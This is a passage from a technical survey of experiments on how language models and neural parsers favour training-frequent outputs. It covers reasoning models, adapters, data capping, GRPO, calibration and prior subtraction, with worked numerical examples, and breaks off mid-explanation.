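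Prompting leaves a model's pretraining prior in place, but that prior doesn't necessarily favour common database relations, since such notations are rare in pretraining text. On COGS, a dataset of generated sentences with formal meanings, Qiu and colleagues found that in-context learning often confused the notations for "a boy", "the boy" and "James". This lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points even when the prompt contained many examples of each, while fine-tuned models distinguished them successfully. The problem seems to be weak knowledge of the output language, which a prompt doesn't easily fix.

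### Reasoning before the answer

Training a model to reason before answering reduces the effect of the pretraining prior but does not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, a September 2024 OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems in steps. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, in all four tasks where they checked this.

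The improvement was larger on unusual tasks. GPT-4 was 3% accurate at forming a word from the second letters of the words in a list, compared with 76% for first letters. The figures for o1-preview were 99.9% and 100%. Accuracy can't show whether a preference remains when both versions of a task are this easy, so McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When they asked o1-preview to sort words that all began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order, which is much less common.

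They suggest that the prior could affect the reasoning as well as the final answer. The model may write probable text at each step, and it may prefer a line of reasoning that leads to a plausible answer. They could not check either possibility because OpenAI did not make the reasoning visible.

### An instruction and low-rank adapters

The pretraining prior could cause errors even when the model has the information to answer correctly. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using counting, shift cipher and acronym tasks, on which the model favours common answers.

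They first tried the simplest remedy, adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also trained the model with low-rank adapters, which keep the original parameters fixed and add a trainable correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices. At rank 8, which they used, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. The method trains more parameters than prompt tuning but fewer than full fine-tuning.

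To prevent the model from simply learning the answers, Zhang and colleagues ensured that no answer token in the test items appeared among the training answers. If the test required the number 43, the model had never seen 43 as an answer during training. They obtained these accuracies:

| | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
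| Adapters throughout the model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Adapters in the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction does not explain how to count or form acronyms, so its effect on those two tasks suggests that the model could already do them to some extent. The adapters had a larger effect, but they required 2,000 to 8,000 training sequences and 50 passes through them, so the model may have learned the tasks themselves during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not the main explanation, because the same training helped much less with multiplication and with writing a given number of letters, where the pretraining prior has little influence. After training, the model's counting accuracy also no longer peaked at multiples of ten, but fell gradually as the sequences became longer.

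The counting results are also relevant to the output prior because the test answers never occurred in training. A model that learned which numbers were common in training would be biased against every correct answer. The model scored 37.5% with adapters throughout and 72.3% with adapters in one layer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower score to overfitting. This is consistent with the idea that training fewer parameters limits the influence of the output prior, but they don't report whether the wrong answers were numbers from the training set. They also chose the layer that performed best, which may make the advantage look larger than it is.

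They then looked for the prior inside the model. They estimated it by asking the model to guess the answer to a cipher before seeing the encoded word, and compared this guess with the predictions they could read from each layer when the model did see the word. Most layers correlated with the prior on either nearly all questions or almost none, which suggests that the prior has an identifiable location. But two methods that tried to remove it by adjusting one direction in the model's internal representations left accuracy on acronyms below that of the original model.

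### Programs with swapped operators

A model can have strong expectations about what a symbol means, as well as about which output is probable. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a definition in the prompt can override expectations about meaning. The researchers gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, with formal rules for executing them, and asked for the final values of the variables.

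In one condition, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction and `<` meant "greater than". In another, unfamiliar symbols from the ancient Caucasian-Albanian script replaced the usual operators and keywords. Both conditions require the model to follow the rules in the prompt, but only the exchanged operators conflict with what it learned in pretraining. The table gives the accuracy of five models on programs written by people, using one of two notations for the rules:

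| Model | Ordinary meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, prompted to reason in steps | 75% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek's DS-Qwen 32B | 93% | 72% | 21% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 100% | 94% | 97% |

Most models did much worse when operators exchanged meanings than when the symbols were unfamiliar, although the unfamiliar symbols made the prompts longer. The newness of the rules therefore cannot be the only reason for the difficulty. Misunderstood notation is also an unlikely reason, since most of the models could match formal rules with plain descriptions almost perfectly, even with exchanged operators.

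Reasoning in steps raised Llama-3.3's accuracy from 29% to 75% when the operators had their ordinary meanings, but its accuracy stayed at 3% to 4% when the meanings were exchanged. A model that executed each step with the operators' usual meanings would produce this pattern. The notation for the rules also affected accuracy. With the other notation, DS-Qwen 32B's accuracy on exchanged operators was only 3%, while o3-mini's rose to 63%.

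Gemini-2.5-pro did well on programs written by people, but not on long, automatically generated ones, which had a median of 794 lines. Its accuracy on the generated programs was 69% with ordinary meanings, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. How well a model follows a definition that contradicts an established meaning therefore depends on the length and complexity of the task as well as on the model.

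These errors differ from the rot-13 errors because the correct final values are not necessarily improbable as text. They are more like GPT-4's failure on uncommon shifts, where the model was familiar with one version of an operation and had to perform another. A prompted parser faces a similar risk when a program symbol's name suggests the wrong relation. Counting training outputs would not reveal that risk, because the misleading association comes from pretraining.

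## Experiments that change the training data, the output notation or the training objective

The output prior comes from the training data, so the most direct way to weaken it is to change how often each output occurs there. Some experiments do this, while others keep the data and change the programs' notation or the training objective. Many of these changes raise accuracy on new combinations, but few affect only the output prior.

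### Capping frequent program templates

Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, limited how many training examples could have the same program template in DROP, a dataset of questions about short texts on history and football games. The programs they used contain only operations, such as taking a minimum or subtracting one number from another. In the original data, 20 of the 111 templates accounted for 90% of the examples. For each template with more than 20 training examples, they kept a random 20. This left 582 training examples, so no template made up more than 3.4% of the set.

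They trained three parsers based on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network. One wrote programs token by token, and the other two built them from the rules of a grammar. One of the grammar-based parsers also used ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations. The accuracies are averages over five runs (in percent):

| Parser | New templates, all examples | New templates, capped | Random split, all examples | Random split, capped |
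|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.0 | 1.6 | 49.8 | 45.4 |
| Grammar | 0.0 | 2.6 | 51.6 | 49.2 |
| Grammar with ELMo | 0.8 | 13.2 | 52.8 | 57.8 |

On a test set of 385 programs with new templates, the gains are roughly 6, 10 and 48 more correct programs, so only the last is substantial. Still, accuracy rose even though the researchers had discarded most of the examples of the common templates. On the random split, two of the three parsers got worse. A weaker output prior could explain this, since common templates are also common in a random test set, but the smaller amount of data could also explain it.

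The cap applies to whole templates, so a fragment that occurs in many templates can remain common. If the 51 occurrences of `river , loc_2` in GeoQuery came from 51 programs with 30 different templates, a cap of 20 per template would remove at most two occurrences.

Oren and colleagues introduced the cap because they expected a parser trained on such skewed data to memorise which questions go with which template. That would be an input shortcut rather than reliance on the output prior, but the gain from the cap is consistent with both explanations.

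### Adding data without changing the proportions

In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) enlarged the training set. They trained small Transformers from scratch on GeoQuery and on SCAN, a generated dataset that maps commands such as "jump twice and turn left" to sequences of actions. For GeoQuery, they invented copies of every place name and used them to write new versions of each example.

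Every example received the same number of new versions, so the relations kept their proportions. Counts of 51 and 4 would become 1,020 and 80 in a dataset 20 times as large. A more even distribution of relations therefore cannot explain any gain on GeoQuery. Zhou and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and reported these average accuracies over five runs (in percent):

| Training data | GeoQuery, new programs | GeoQuery, standard split | SCAN, "around right" |
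|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.4 | 64.5 | 19.9 |
| 2 times as large | 45.9 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| 20 times as large | 47.9 | 68.2 | 99.4 |
| 200 times as large | 45.7 | 65.5 | 99.0 |

The improvement is very large on SCAN but at most 5.5 points on new GeoQuery programs. The standard deviation between runs was 3 to 4 points for most of these figures. When the outputs for the same questions were SQL queries, doubling the data lowered accuracy from 29.7% to 26.1%.

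Zhou and colleagues argue that a varied dataset is harder to memorise, which makes the model more likely to learn how the parts combine. They tested this with an even simpler form of augmentation, copying the entire vocabulary 200 times and rewriting the whole dataset in each copy. The copies added no new information about the task. Accuracy on SCAN still rose to 95.5%, but on new GeoQuery programs it was 43.6%, practically the same as without augmentation.

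They also made some examples recur more often. For the first 20% of training steps, they trained the model on only a fifth of the examples. They then gradually added the rest until the dataset was complete after 80% of the steps. Accuracy on new GeoQuery programs fell from 42.4% to 24.8%. When the initial subset contained only a fifth of the primitives (basic units such as place names), accuracy fell to 1.7%.

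Repeated training on a narrow set of examples also harmed a pretrained model during fine-tuning. On the dataset 20 times as large, T5-Base scored 72.0% on new programs with ordinary training and 51.1% when training began with a fifth of the primitives. The larger dataset did not clearly help T5-Base, since its accuracy was 67.7% without augmentation and the standard deviation over three runs with augmentation was 10.8 points. The harm from repetition could come from memorising either the questions or the programs, because the repeated examples contain both.

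### Holding out equivalent compositions

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) examined which combinations a training set should leave out. Each input was a sequence of function names and a string of six letters, and the output was the string those functions produced. This is the reverse of semantic parsing, because the program is in the input.

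Different sequences of functions can give the same result. For example, one function might keep only the vowels, another return the most frequent letter and a third sort letters alphabetically. If the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, several orders of these functions return that vowel. A test sequence may therefore be new even though its overall operation appeared in training.

Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same result for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, and grouped sequences linked by equivalence into classes. They then varied how many test sequences had equivalents in the training data, while keeping the test set the same size. For small Transformers that wrote only the final result, accuracy rose from near zero when the training and test sets shared no classes to roughly 80% when they shared all of them.

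The low threshold for equivalence was important. When Pruthi and colleagues required results to match for 95% of the strings, accuracy was 84% even on a split meant to have no equivalents in training, because weaker equivalents remained in the training data. With the 1% threshold, accuracy was 4%.

Holding out a class of sequences also removes their outputs from the training data. For example, if every sequence that returns the most frequent vowel is in the test set, the training outputs will contain fewer single vowels. This change in the output distribution could contribute to the model's failure on the held-out sequences.

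One version of the experiment avoids this problem. Its functions were lookup tables that replaced each letter with a different one. Because the input strings were uniformly random and the tables were one-to-one, the outputs were also uniformly random whatever functions the sequence contained, so the output prior was flat in every split. The models that wrote only the final result still got 0% on new sequences of two to six functions. When Pruthi and colleagues padded the sequences with a function that leaves the string unchanged, which creates exactly equivalent sequences, accuracy was nearly perfect. Models can therefore fail completely on new combinations even when the output prior is flat.

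Pruthi and colleagues found a similar dependence on equivalents in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, when they trained low-rank adapters to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially for test functions that had other implementations in the training data, and only slightly for those that did not. Each condition used the same number of training examples, and replacing the function names with random strings did not change the pattern. However, other implementations of a function also add its typical results to the training outputs, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gain.

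### A control for changes in the questions

Each training example pairs a question with an output, so all these experiments on training data changed the questions as well as the outputs. When Oren and colleagues discarded programs with a common template, they also discarded their questions. The parser then had less chance to memorise the wording of those questions, and the remaining rare examples made up a larger share of its training. Either change could improve accuracy on new templates, even if the parser had never relied on the output prior.

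In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained on a quarter of SMCalFlow-CS but always kept the same cross-domain examples. Accuracy was 36.7% when the other examples were easy, 38.4% when they were hard and 39.4% with a mixture. The balance between single-domain and cross-domain programs did not change, so it cannot explain these small differences. But testing the output prior requires changing the balance of outputs while keeping the questions constant.

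One could achieve this with meaningless questions. Take the GeoQuery training set in which `river , loc_2` occurs 51 times and `river , traverse_2` 4 times, and add 47 questions made of nonsense words and a place name. Two versions of the dataset would give these questions different programs:

| Version | Program for each nonsense question | `river , loc_2` | `river , traverse_2` |
|---|---|---|---|
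| Balanced | `answer ( intersection ( river , traverse_2 ( m0 ) ) )` | 51 | 51 |
| Unbalanced | `answer ( intersection ( traverse_2 ( m0 ) , river ) )` | 51 | 4 |

The two programs consist of the same tokens and have the same meaning, since the order inside an intersection doesn't matter. Both versions of the training data contain the same questions and give the model equally little information about the words "flows through". They differ only in how often `traverse_2` directly follows `river ,`.

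If the output prior causes the river error, a parser trained on the balanced version should write `loc_2` in place of `traverse_2` less often on ordinary questions, and make the reverse mistake more often. Scoring would have to accept either order of the arguments, and the experiment would need many pairs of symbols and several training runs. A positive result would be strong evidence that the prior causes the error, but a negative result would be weaker evidence against it, because the parser might learn to use the added programs only for questions with nonsense words.

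### Writing the same trees in different notations

Changing the notation of the programs leaves the questions and their meanings unchanged, which avoids the problem with paired examples. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, did this with PIZZA, a dataset of pizza and drink orders. They wrote the same trees in six notations and verified that each could be converted back without loss. For "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese", the plain-word version is `pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni`, and a version with symbols is `p 1 +cheese pepperoni`.

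They trained low-rank adapters for two small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and LFM2.5-350M, on orders generated by a grammar. The test set consisted of 1,357 orders written by people. Besides exact match, they counted silent errors, which are outputs that form a valid order but not the one the customer asked for. Invalid outputs and refusals are less harmful because the software can detect them and ask again. With the full training pool, the results were as follows (in percent, averaged over five runs):

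| Notation | Tokens per order (Qwen) | Qwen, exact match | Qwen, silent errors | LFM2, exact match | LFM2, silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bracketed notation | 44 | 85.8 | 10.3 | 74.0 | 17.9 |
| JSON | 44 | 81.6 | 14.9 | 70.7 | 19.1 |
| Brackets with one-letter labels | 32 | 75.2 | 17.4 | 70.8 | 16.9 |
| Pairs such as `extra=cheese` | 22 | 85.9 | 11.6 | 71.6 | 21.4 |
| Symbols | 11 | 79.7 | 8.3 | 72.0 | 13.1 |
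| Plain words | 11 | 87.5 | 4.5 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

Shorter outputs did not make the models more accurate. Replacing the labels in the bracketed notation with single letters lowered Qwen's accuracy by more than 10 points. Plain words did better than symbols on both models, although the two notations have the same structure and nearly the same length. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to natural vocabulary, presumably because it lets the model use more of what it learned in pretraining.

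On Qwen, plain words reduced silent errors by 5.8 points compared with the original notation, but invalid outputs rose from 0.6% to 4.6%, so total errors fell by less than 2 points. Plain words mostly made errors easier to detect. Compared with the notation with symbols, plain words produced fewer silent errors, invalid outputs and refusals.

These results do not measure a preference for frequent outputs, because Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the silent errors with training frequencies. A silent error can replace a common topping with a rare one or the reverse. For example, Qwen made a silent error with negation in 2.0% of orders with the original notation and 0.2% with plain words, where the output contains "no onions" much as a customer would say it. These errors include both lost and added negations. If most toppings in the training orders are not negated, losing a negation would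 shift the output towards the more frequent form, and adding one would shift it away.

The models wrongly refused between 2.1% and 10.1% of real orders, and they may have done so by applying a learned rule too broadly. Training had taught them to refuse orders with an unknown word, and at least 96% of the wrongly refused orders contained a word that the training grammar never used. The output prior could also explain these refusals, because 30% of each training set consisted of inputs that the model had to refuse.

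Trigram scores could not be compared directly across the notations either. An average order has about 43 trigrams in the original notation and 8 in plain words, so one wrong token affects a much larger share of the plain version. A fairer comparison would convert every output back into a tree and count how often each combination of tree symbols occurs in training, since these counts are the same for all six notations.

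### Tying program tokens to words in the question

A change of objective can make the parser use the question more while the training examples stay the same. Besides capping templates, Oren and colleagues tried this on four datasets with SQL queries, including GeoQuery. Their parsers used attention, which assigns a weight to each word of the question whenever the parser writes a token. A separate program first aligned question words with SQL tokens, for example "largest" with `max`. Training then added the following term to the loss for each aligned token:

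−log Σᵢ pᵢ

The sum covers the question words aligned with the token, and pᵢ is the attention weight on word i. The term is small when the parser attends to the right words. Another change gave the parser a record of how much attention each question word had already received, which made it easier to detect words it had not used.

Together, the two changes raised accuracy on GeoQuery programs with new templates from 19.1% to 34.7%, but on the random split only from 70.1% to 72.6%. The parser was trained on the same programs equally often with and without the changes, so a weaker output prior in the data cannot explain the gain. This result supports the view that the original parser made too little use of the question.

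Across the four datasets, 75.7% of the original parser's errors were templates from the training set. This share fell to 62.6% with supervised attention and to 59.8% with the record of past attention. But a lower share does not guarantee better programs. For the grammar-based parser, 26.2% of errors were training templates, but its accuracy on new templates was just 14.1%, compared with 10.8% for the original parser.

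### Rewarding whole outputs

Fu and Liu compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates the gold output token by token, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that rewarded whole outputs in their setup. They suspected that SFT encourages models to reproduce common fragments, because an output can look right token by token and still combine the parts wrongly.

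GRPO samples several outputs for each training question, eight in their experiments, and gives each a reward r. It then calculates an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two of the eight outputs are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so the advantage is 1.73 for the correct outputs and −0.58 for the rest. If the wrong outputs contain `loc_2` where the correct output has `traverse_2`, training lowers the probability of `loc_2` in that context.

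This only works if the model already produces the correct output some of the time. When all eight outputs are wrong, they get the same reward, so the advantage gives no direction for updating the model. A program with a 1% chance of being sampled appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

Fu and Liu tested two rewards. The binary reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gives partial credit, with a weight of 0.1 for including the right primitive actions and 0.2 for following the right pattern. If the correct output is `JUMP JUMP LTURN`, the output `RUN RUN WALK` earns 0.2, because it follows the right pattern (one action twice, then a different one) but contains none of the right actions.

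The accuracies are averages over three runs (in percent). The MCD splits of CFQ keep combinations in the training and test sets as different as possible:

| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.88 | 18.49 | 23.44 | 18.41 | 22.68 | 21.81 |
| SCAN, turn left | 69.03 | 71.52 | 70.74 | 78.06 | 79.13 | 78.76 |
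| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.88 | 82.09 | 83.23 | 83.15 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.36 | 52.48 | 52.07 | 73.65 | 75.27 | 77.90 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.21 | 45.92 | 46.17 | 28.21 | 32.14 | 33.76 |
| CFQ, MCD1 | 91.04 | 91.35 | 92.10 | 88.52 | 89.23 | 89.16 |
| CFQ, MCD2 | 74.85 | 76.44 | 76.16 | 73.98 | 75.73 | 77.33 |
| CFQ, MCD3 | 77.42 | 81.46 | 83.44 | 73.67 | 76.54 | 75.86 |

GRPO did better than SFT in every comparison, with either reward. The individual gains on GeoQuery are uncertain because few test items separate the two methods. Llama's gain of 2.1 points on the template split, for example, is about 6 of 276 items. The CFQ test sets have 11,968 items each, so chance in which items were chosen matters much less there.

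### Trigram frequencies after reinforcement learning

To test whether GRPO reduced the preference for common fragments, Fu and Liu scored the wrong predictions with their variant of the trigram measure. It averages the relative frequency in training of the trigrams that appear in the prediction but not in the gold output. In the river error, only the three trigrams with `loc_2` count, so the brackets and symbols that both programs contain do not dilute the result as they do in the original score.

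On both CFQ and GeoQuery, the wrong predictions had a lower average frequency after GRPO than after SFT. This frequency was lower with the composite reward than with the binary one, especially on CFQ. Fu and Liu show these results only in a chart, without exact values. They interpret the results as evidence that SFT relies more on frequent patterns and that rewarding primitives and structure makes the model less likely to copy them.

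Unlike the original comparison, the variant has the weakness that it ignores how often the correct trigrams occur in training. An incorrect trigram that occurs 51 times gets the same score whether the correct one occurs 4 times or 80 times, although the error favours the more frequent option only in the first case. Trigrams that never occur in training also count as zero, so a model could get a lower score by producing more malformed outputs.

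The two methods also leave different sets of errors. Suppose SFT makes 100 errors, of which 40 contain fragments with an average count of 60 and the other 60 contain fragments with an average count of 10. The overall average is 30. If GRPO corrects 25 errors from the first group and changes nothing else, the average falls to 20. GRPO would then make fewer errors with frequent fragments, but perhaps only because those items were easier to correct. Here too, comparing the models on the items that both get wrong would resolve this.

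### Reranking outputs the model can already produce

Fu and Liu also sampled up to ten outputs per question and counted a question as solved if any of them was correct. The results for CFQ MCD3 and the length split of SCAN were as follows (in percent):

| | CFQ, 1 sample | CFQ, 5 samples | CFQ, 10 samples | SCAN, 1 sample | SCAN, 5 samples | SCAN, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.90 | 82.21 | 83.28 | 11.02 | 20.69 | 23.77 |
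| GRPO, binary | 81.57 | 82.66 | 83.42 | 18.57 | 21.10 | 23.81 |
| GRPO, composite | 83.42 | 83.53 | 83.61 | 23.85 | 24.21 | 24.39 |

With ten attempts per question, the three models solved almost the same number of questions. With the composite reward, GRPO solved about as many questions in one attempt as SFT did in ten. GRPO seems to have mostly raised the probability of correct outputs that the SFT model could already produce, and to have taught the model few new combinations.

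Comparing one sample with ten helps show whether the prior outweighs what a model has learned or only fills in for missing knowledge. On CFQ, the SFT model failed on 22.1% of the questions with one sample and on 16.7% with ten. For the 5.4% it got right only with more samples, it had learned enough to give the correct query a noticeable probability, but it usually gave another query a higher one. A preference for common outputs could explain this, although the sampling results don't show that those other queries were more common in training. For the remaining 16.7%, the model either had not learned the combination or gave it too low a probability to appear in ten samples.

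Training with GRPO alone was unstable, so Fu and Liu first trained each model with SFT and then continued with GRPO. They therefore compared SFT alone with SFT followed by GRPO. They don't report a control in which SFT continues for the same additional time, so some of the gain could come from longer training rather than from GRPO.

Another of their results makes it harder to attribute the model's accuracy to rewarding correct combinations. They trained Llama on CFQ MCD3 with only the part of the composite reward that checks for the right primitives. This part ignores the primitives' order, so it gives no information about how to combine them. Accuracy was 81.60%, practically the same as the 81.46% with the binary reward, which requires the whole query to be correct.

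### Preference training on narrow data

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with two methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, while Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can use single responses labelled good or bad. The researchers used three Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and introduced a misleading pattern into either 10% or 90% of the training data.

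Three of their nine patterns are similar to an output prior because they restrict the outputs. One made "no answer" the preferred response to questions about a document, another limited answers in maths problems to the numbers 1 to 5, and a third limited responses to a vocabulary of three words. Patterns that added a date or a particular word to every correct answer are also regularities in the output, but they don't restrict the rest of the answer. A pattern that placed the answer late in the document is a cue in the input.

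The average accuracies for the three restricted outputs were (in percent):

| Pattern and share of the data | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No answer", 10% | 46.5 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| "No answer", 90% | 10.8 | 28.4 | 20.0 |
| Answers from 1 to 5, 10% | 53.8 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| Answers from 1 to 5, 90% | 64.3 | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Three-word vocabulary, 10% | 38.5 | 40.1 | 38.4 |
| Three-word vocabulary, 90% | 32.9 | 37.1 | 39.9 |

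The "no answer" pattern is the closest to an extreme output prior, since one response dominates the training data whatever the question is. When the pattern's share of the data rose to 90%, SFT lost 36 points and DPO lost less than 3. KTO was less consistent, as the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it fell from 29.7% to 6.9%.

With maths answers from 1 to 5, SFT improved when the pattern became more common, the opposite of what an output prior would predict. This may be because the worked solution before the final number provides strong evidence for it. The inputs also differed, because the researchers had to change the questions, for example by adding an instruction to divide the result by 20.

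DPO may have been stable mainly because it was trained less. Shuieh and colleagues trained SFT for three passes through the data and the other methods for one, with a learning rate almost seven times as high for SFT as for DPO. A model that changes less during training will pick up less of any pattern in the data, including useful ones. DPO's accuracy on questions about documents stayed between 28% and 31% under all four patterns and at both levels, whereas SFT's ranged from 11% to 47%. Attributing this difference to the objective would require comparing the methods after they had learned the intended task equally well.

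## Experiments that withhold the input or subtract the output prior

Changing the training data or the objective produces a new model, which may differ from the old one in more than its output prior. Researchers can also experiment on an already trained model, either by removing the input and recording what the model still predicts or by estimating the output prior and subtracting it from the model's scores.

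### Removing the video from video questions

In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) withheld the input from models that answer multiple-choice questions about short videos. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with low-rank adapters on about 57,000 questions from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a set of clips of simple actions with objects. Each question had three or four descriptions as options, such as pushing an object from left to right or from right to left.

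They first discarded the questions that the original model could answer without the video. The model got each question three times as text alone, with the options in a different order each time, and a question was out if the model was right all three times. They filtered the test sets in the same way. One of these, Perception Test, has different videos, questions and options from SSv2. The accuracies were (in percent):

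| | SSv2, with video | SSv2, text alone | Perception Test, with video | Perception Test, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.1 | 19.3 | 61.1 | 21.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 | 61.1 | 38.3 |

On SSv2, adding the video to the text raised the model's score by 29.8 points before fine-tuning and by 39.8 points after. On Perception Test, fine-tuning raised accuracy from the text alone by 17.0 points, but accuracy with the video did not change. Shin and colleagues concluded that a shortcut through the text had replaced some of the model's use of the video.

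The 17.0-point gain overstates what the model learned from the text. Filtering pushed the original model's text-only accuracy 12 points below the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. A fine-tuned model that guessed at random would therefore appear to gain 12 points, and only the remaining 5 are above chance. The evidence from SSv2 is much stronger, because 49.8% is nearly twice the chance level of 25.7%.

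A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut reduced accuracy on Perception Test. Shin and colleagues found the directions in the model's internal representations that are most active when it reads text without a video, and prevented fine-tuning from changing how the model responds to them. On SSv2, accuracy with the video was almost unchanged at 89.2%, while accuracy from the text alone fell to 25.3%. On Perception Test, accuracy with the video rose to 64.3%. Blocking the same number of random directions gave 62.1%, so about 2 points of the improvement depended on which directions were blocked.

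The model still had the question and the options, so this shortcut is not purely an output prior. The outputs were single letters that occurred nearly equally often, so always choosing the most common letter would score only 26.6% on SSv2. Reshuffling the options in every pass through the training data also made almost no difference to text-only accuracy.

However, the descriptions behind the letters may have had their own prior. For eight of the 16 groups of actions, only two descriptions could be correct, and Shin and colleagues added two fillers that were never correct. A model that learned to rule out the fillers would score 50% on these questions without the video, which would raise its overall text-only accuracy on SSv2 from about 26% to 36%. Shin and colleagues did not make this calculation or identify which regularities the model used. Fine-tuning on two datasets with freely written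 options also raised text-only accuracy, by 8.1 and 11.6 points, so the fillers can't be the whole explanation.

A missing video is an unusual input, which could by itself change the model's behaviour. To check this, Shin and colleagues kept the video in the input but blocked attention from the text to the video. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 49.5% on SSv2 and 38.4% on Perception Test, practically the same as with no video. Blocked attention was also absent from training, but two such different ways of hiding the video are unlikely to distort the result equally.

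### Content-free prompts

To withhold the input during in-context learning, researchers can keep the worked examples and replace the new input with a meaningless string. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, then "N/A" in place of the next review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Since there was no review to judge, the preference must come from the prompt or from pretraining.

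The order of the examples in a prompt affects predictions, as does how often each answer occurs. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the smallest GPT-3 model that Zhao and colleagues tested predicted "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. They call this recency bias. Predictions on a content-free input reflect this bias together with the effects of answer frequency and pretraining, so they measure more than an output prior.

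Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability the same answer gets with a content-free input. In the example above, the corrected model would choose "Positive" only if GPT-3 gave it a probability above 61.8%. They averaged the probabilities over three content-free inputs, namely "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word. For longer answers they corrected only the first token, because it largely determined the rest.

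Calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at classifying news articles by topic from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt contained no examples. With eight examples, accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 84.3%. On film reviews with eight examples, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3%. The improvements show that the bias caused many errors in some tasks, but they don't separate the effect of the pretraining prior from that of the examples.

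The estimate also depends on the choice of meaningless string. On the news task with no examples, accuracy was 48.5% without calibration, 57.3% when calibrated with "abc", and 64.5% with "N/A".

In some tasks, a neutral string meant to reveal the model's bias introduces a new one. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two match, and the model leans towards a positive judgement for that reason. A neutral string can also miss a bias that only appears with the task's vocabulary. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence that random words from a task's own dataset can push a model strongly towards certain labels.

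Zhao and colleagues left open whether calibration would also help fine-tuned models. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) tested meaningless inputs with in-context learning and prompt-based fine-tuning on eight classification datasets. It reports that selecting meaningless inputs that fit well with the wording of the answer improved results further. Classification is easier than semantic parsing because the model chooses from a short list of labels instead of writing a sequence.

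### How much of the prior to subtract

Prior subtraction chooses the output y that maximises

log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

where λ sets how much of the prior to remove. At λ = 0, this is ordinary decoding. At λ = 1, it divides by the whole prior, which is the right correction when all outputs are equally common in the test set. Contextual calibration is also a case of λ = 1, with content-free inputs supplying the estimate of p(y).

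Take the parser from the river example that gave `loc_2` 56% and `traverse_2` 44%. After subtraction, the odds in favour of `traverse_2` are

(0.44 / 0.56) × (51 / 4)^λ

This raises `traverse_2` to 74% at λ = 0.5, compared with 91% for the full correction at λ = 1. The parser's choice already changes at λ = 0.095, because its top candidates had nearly equal probabilities before the correction and the prior is very uneven.

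Choosing λ means making an assumption about how common each program is in the test set. If people phrase each program as they did in training, subtraction is the right correction when the test prior q(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1−λ). Setting λ = 0.5 therefore assumes that `loc_2` is 3.6 times as common as `traverse_2` in the test set, down from 12.75 times in training.

To see the cost of a wrong assumption, suppose the wording of every question favours one relation by 10 to 1, and favours the correct one in 10 cases out of 11. When the wording favours `traverse_2`, the parser gives the probabilities above. It therefore writes `loc_2` for every question without subtraction, whereas with λ = 0.5 or λ = 1 it follows the wording:

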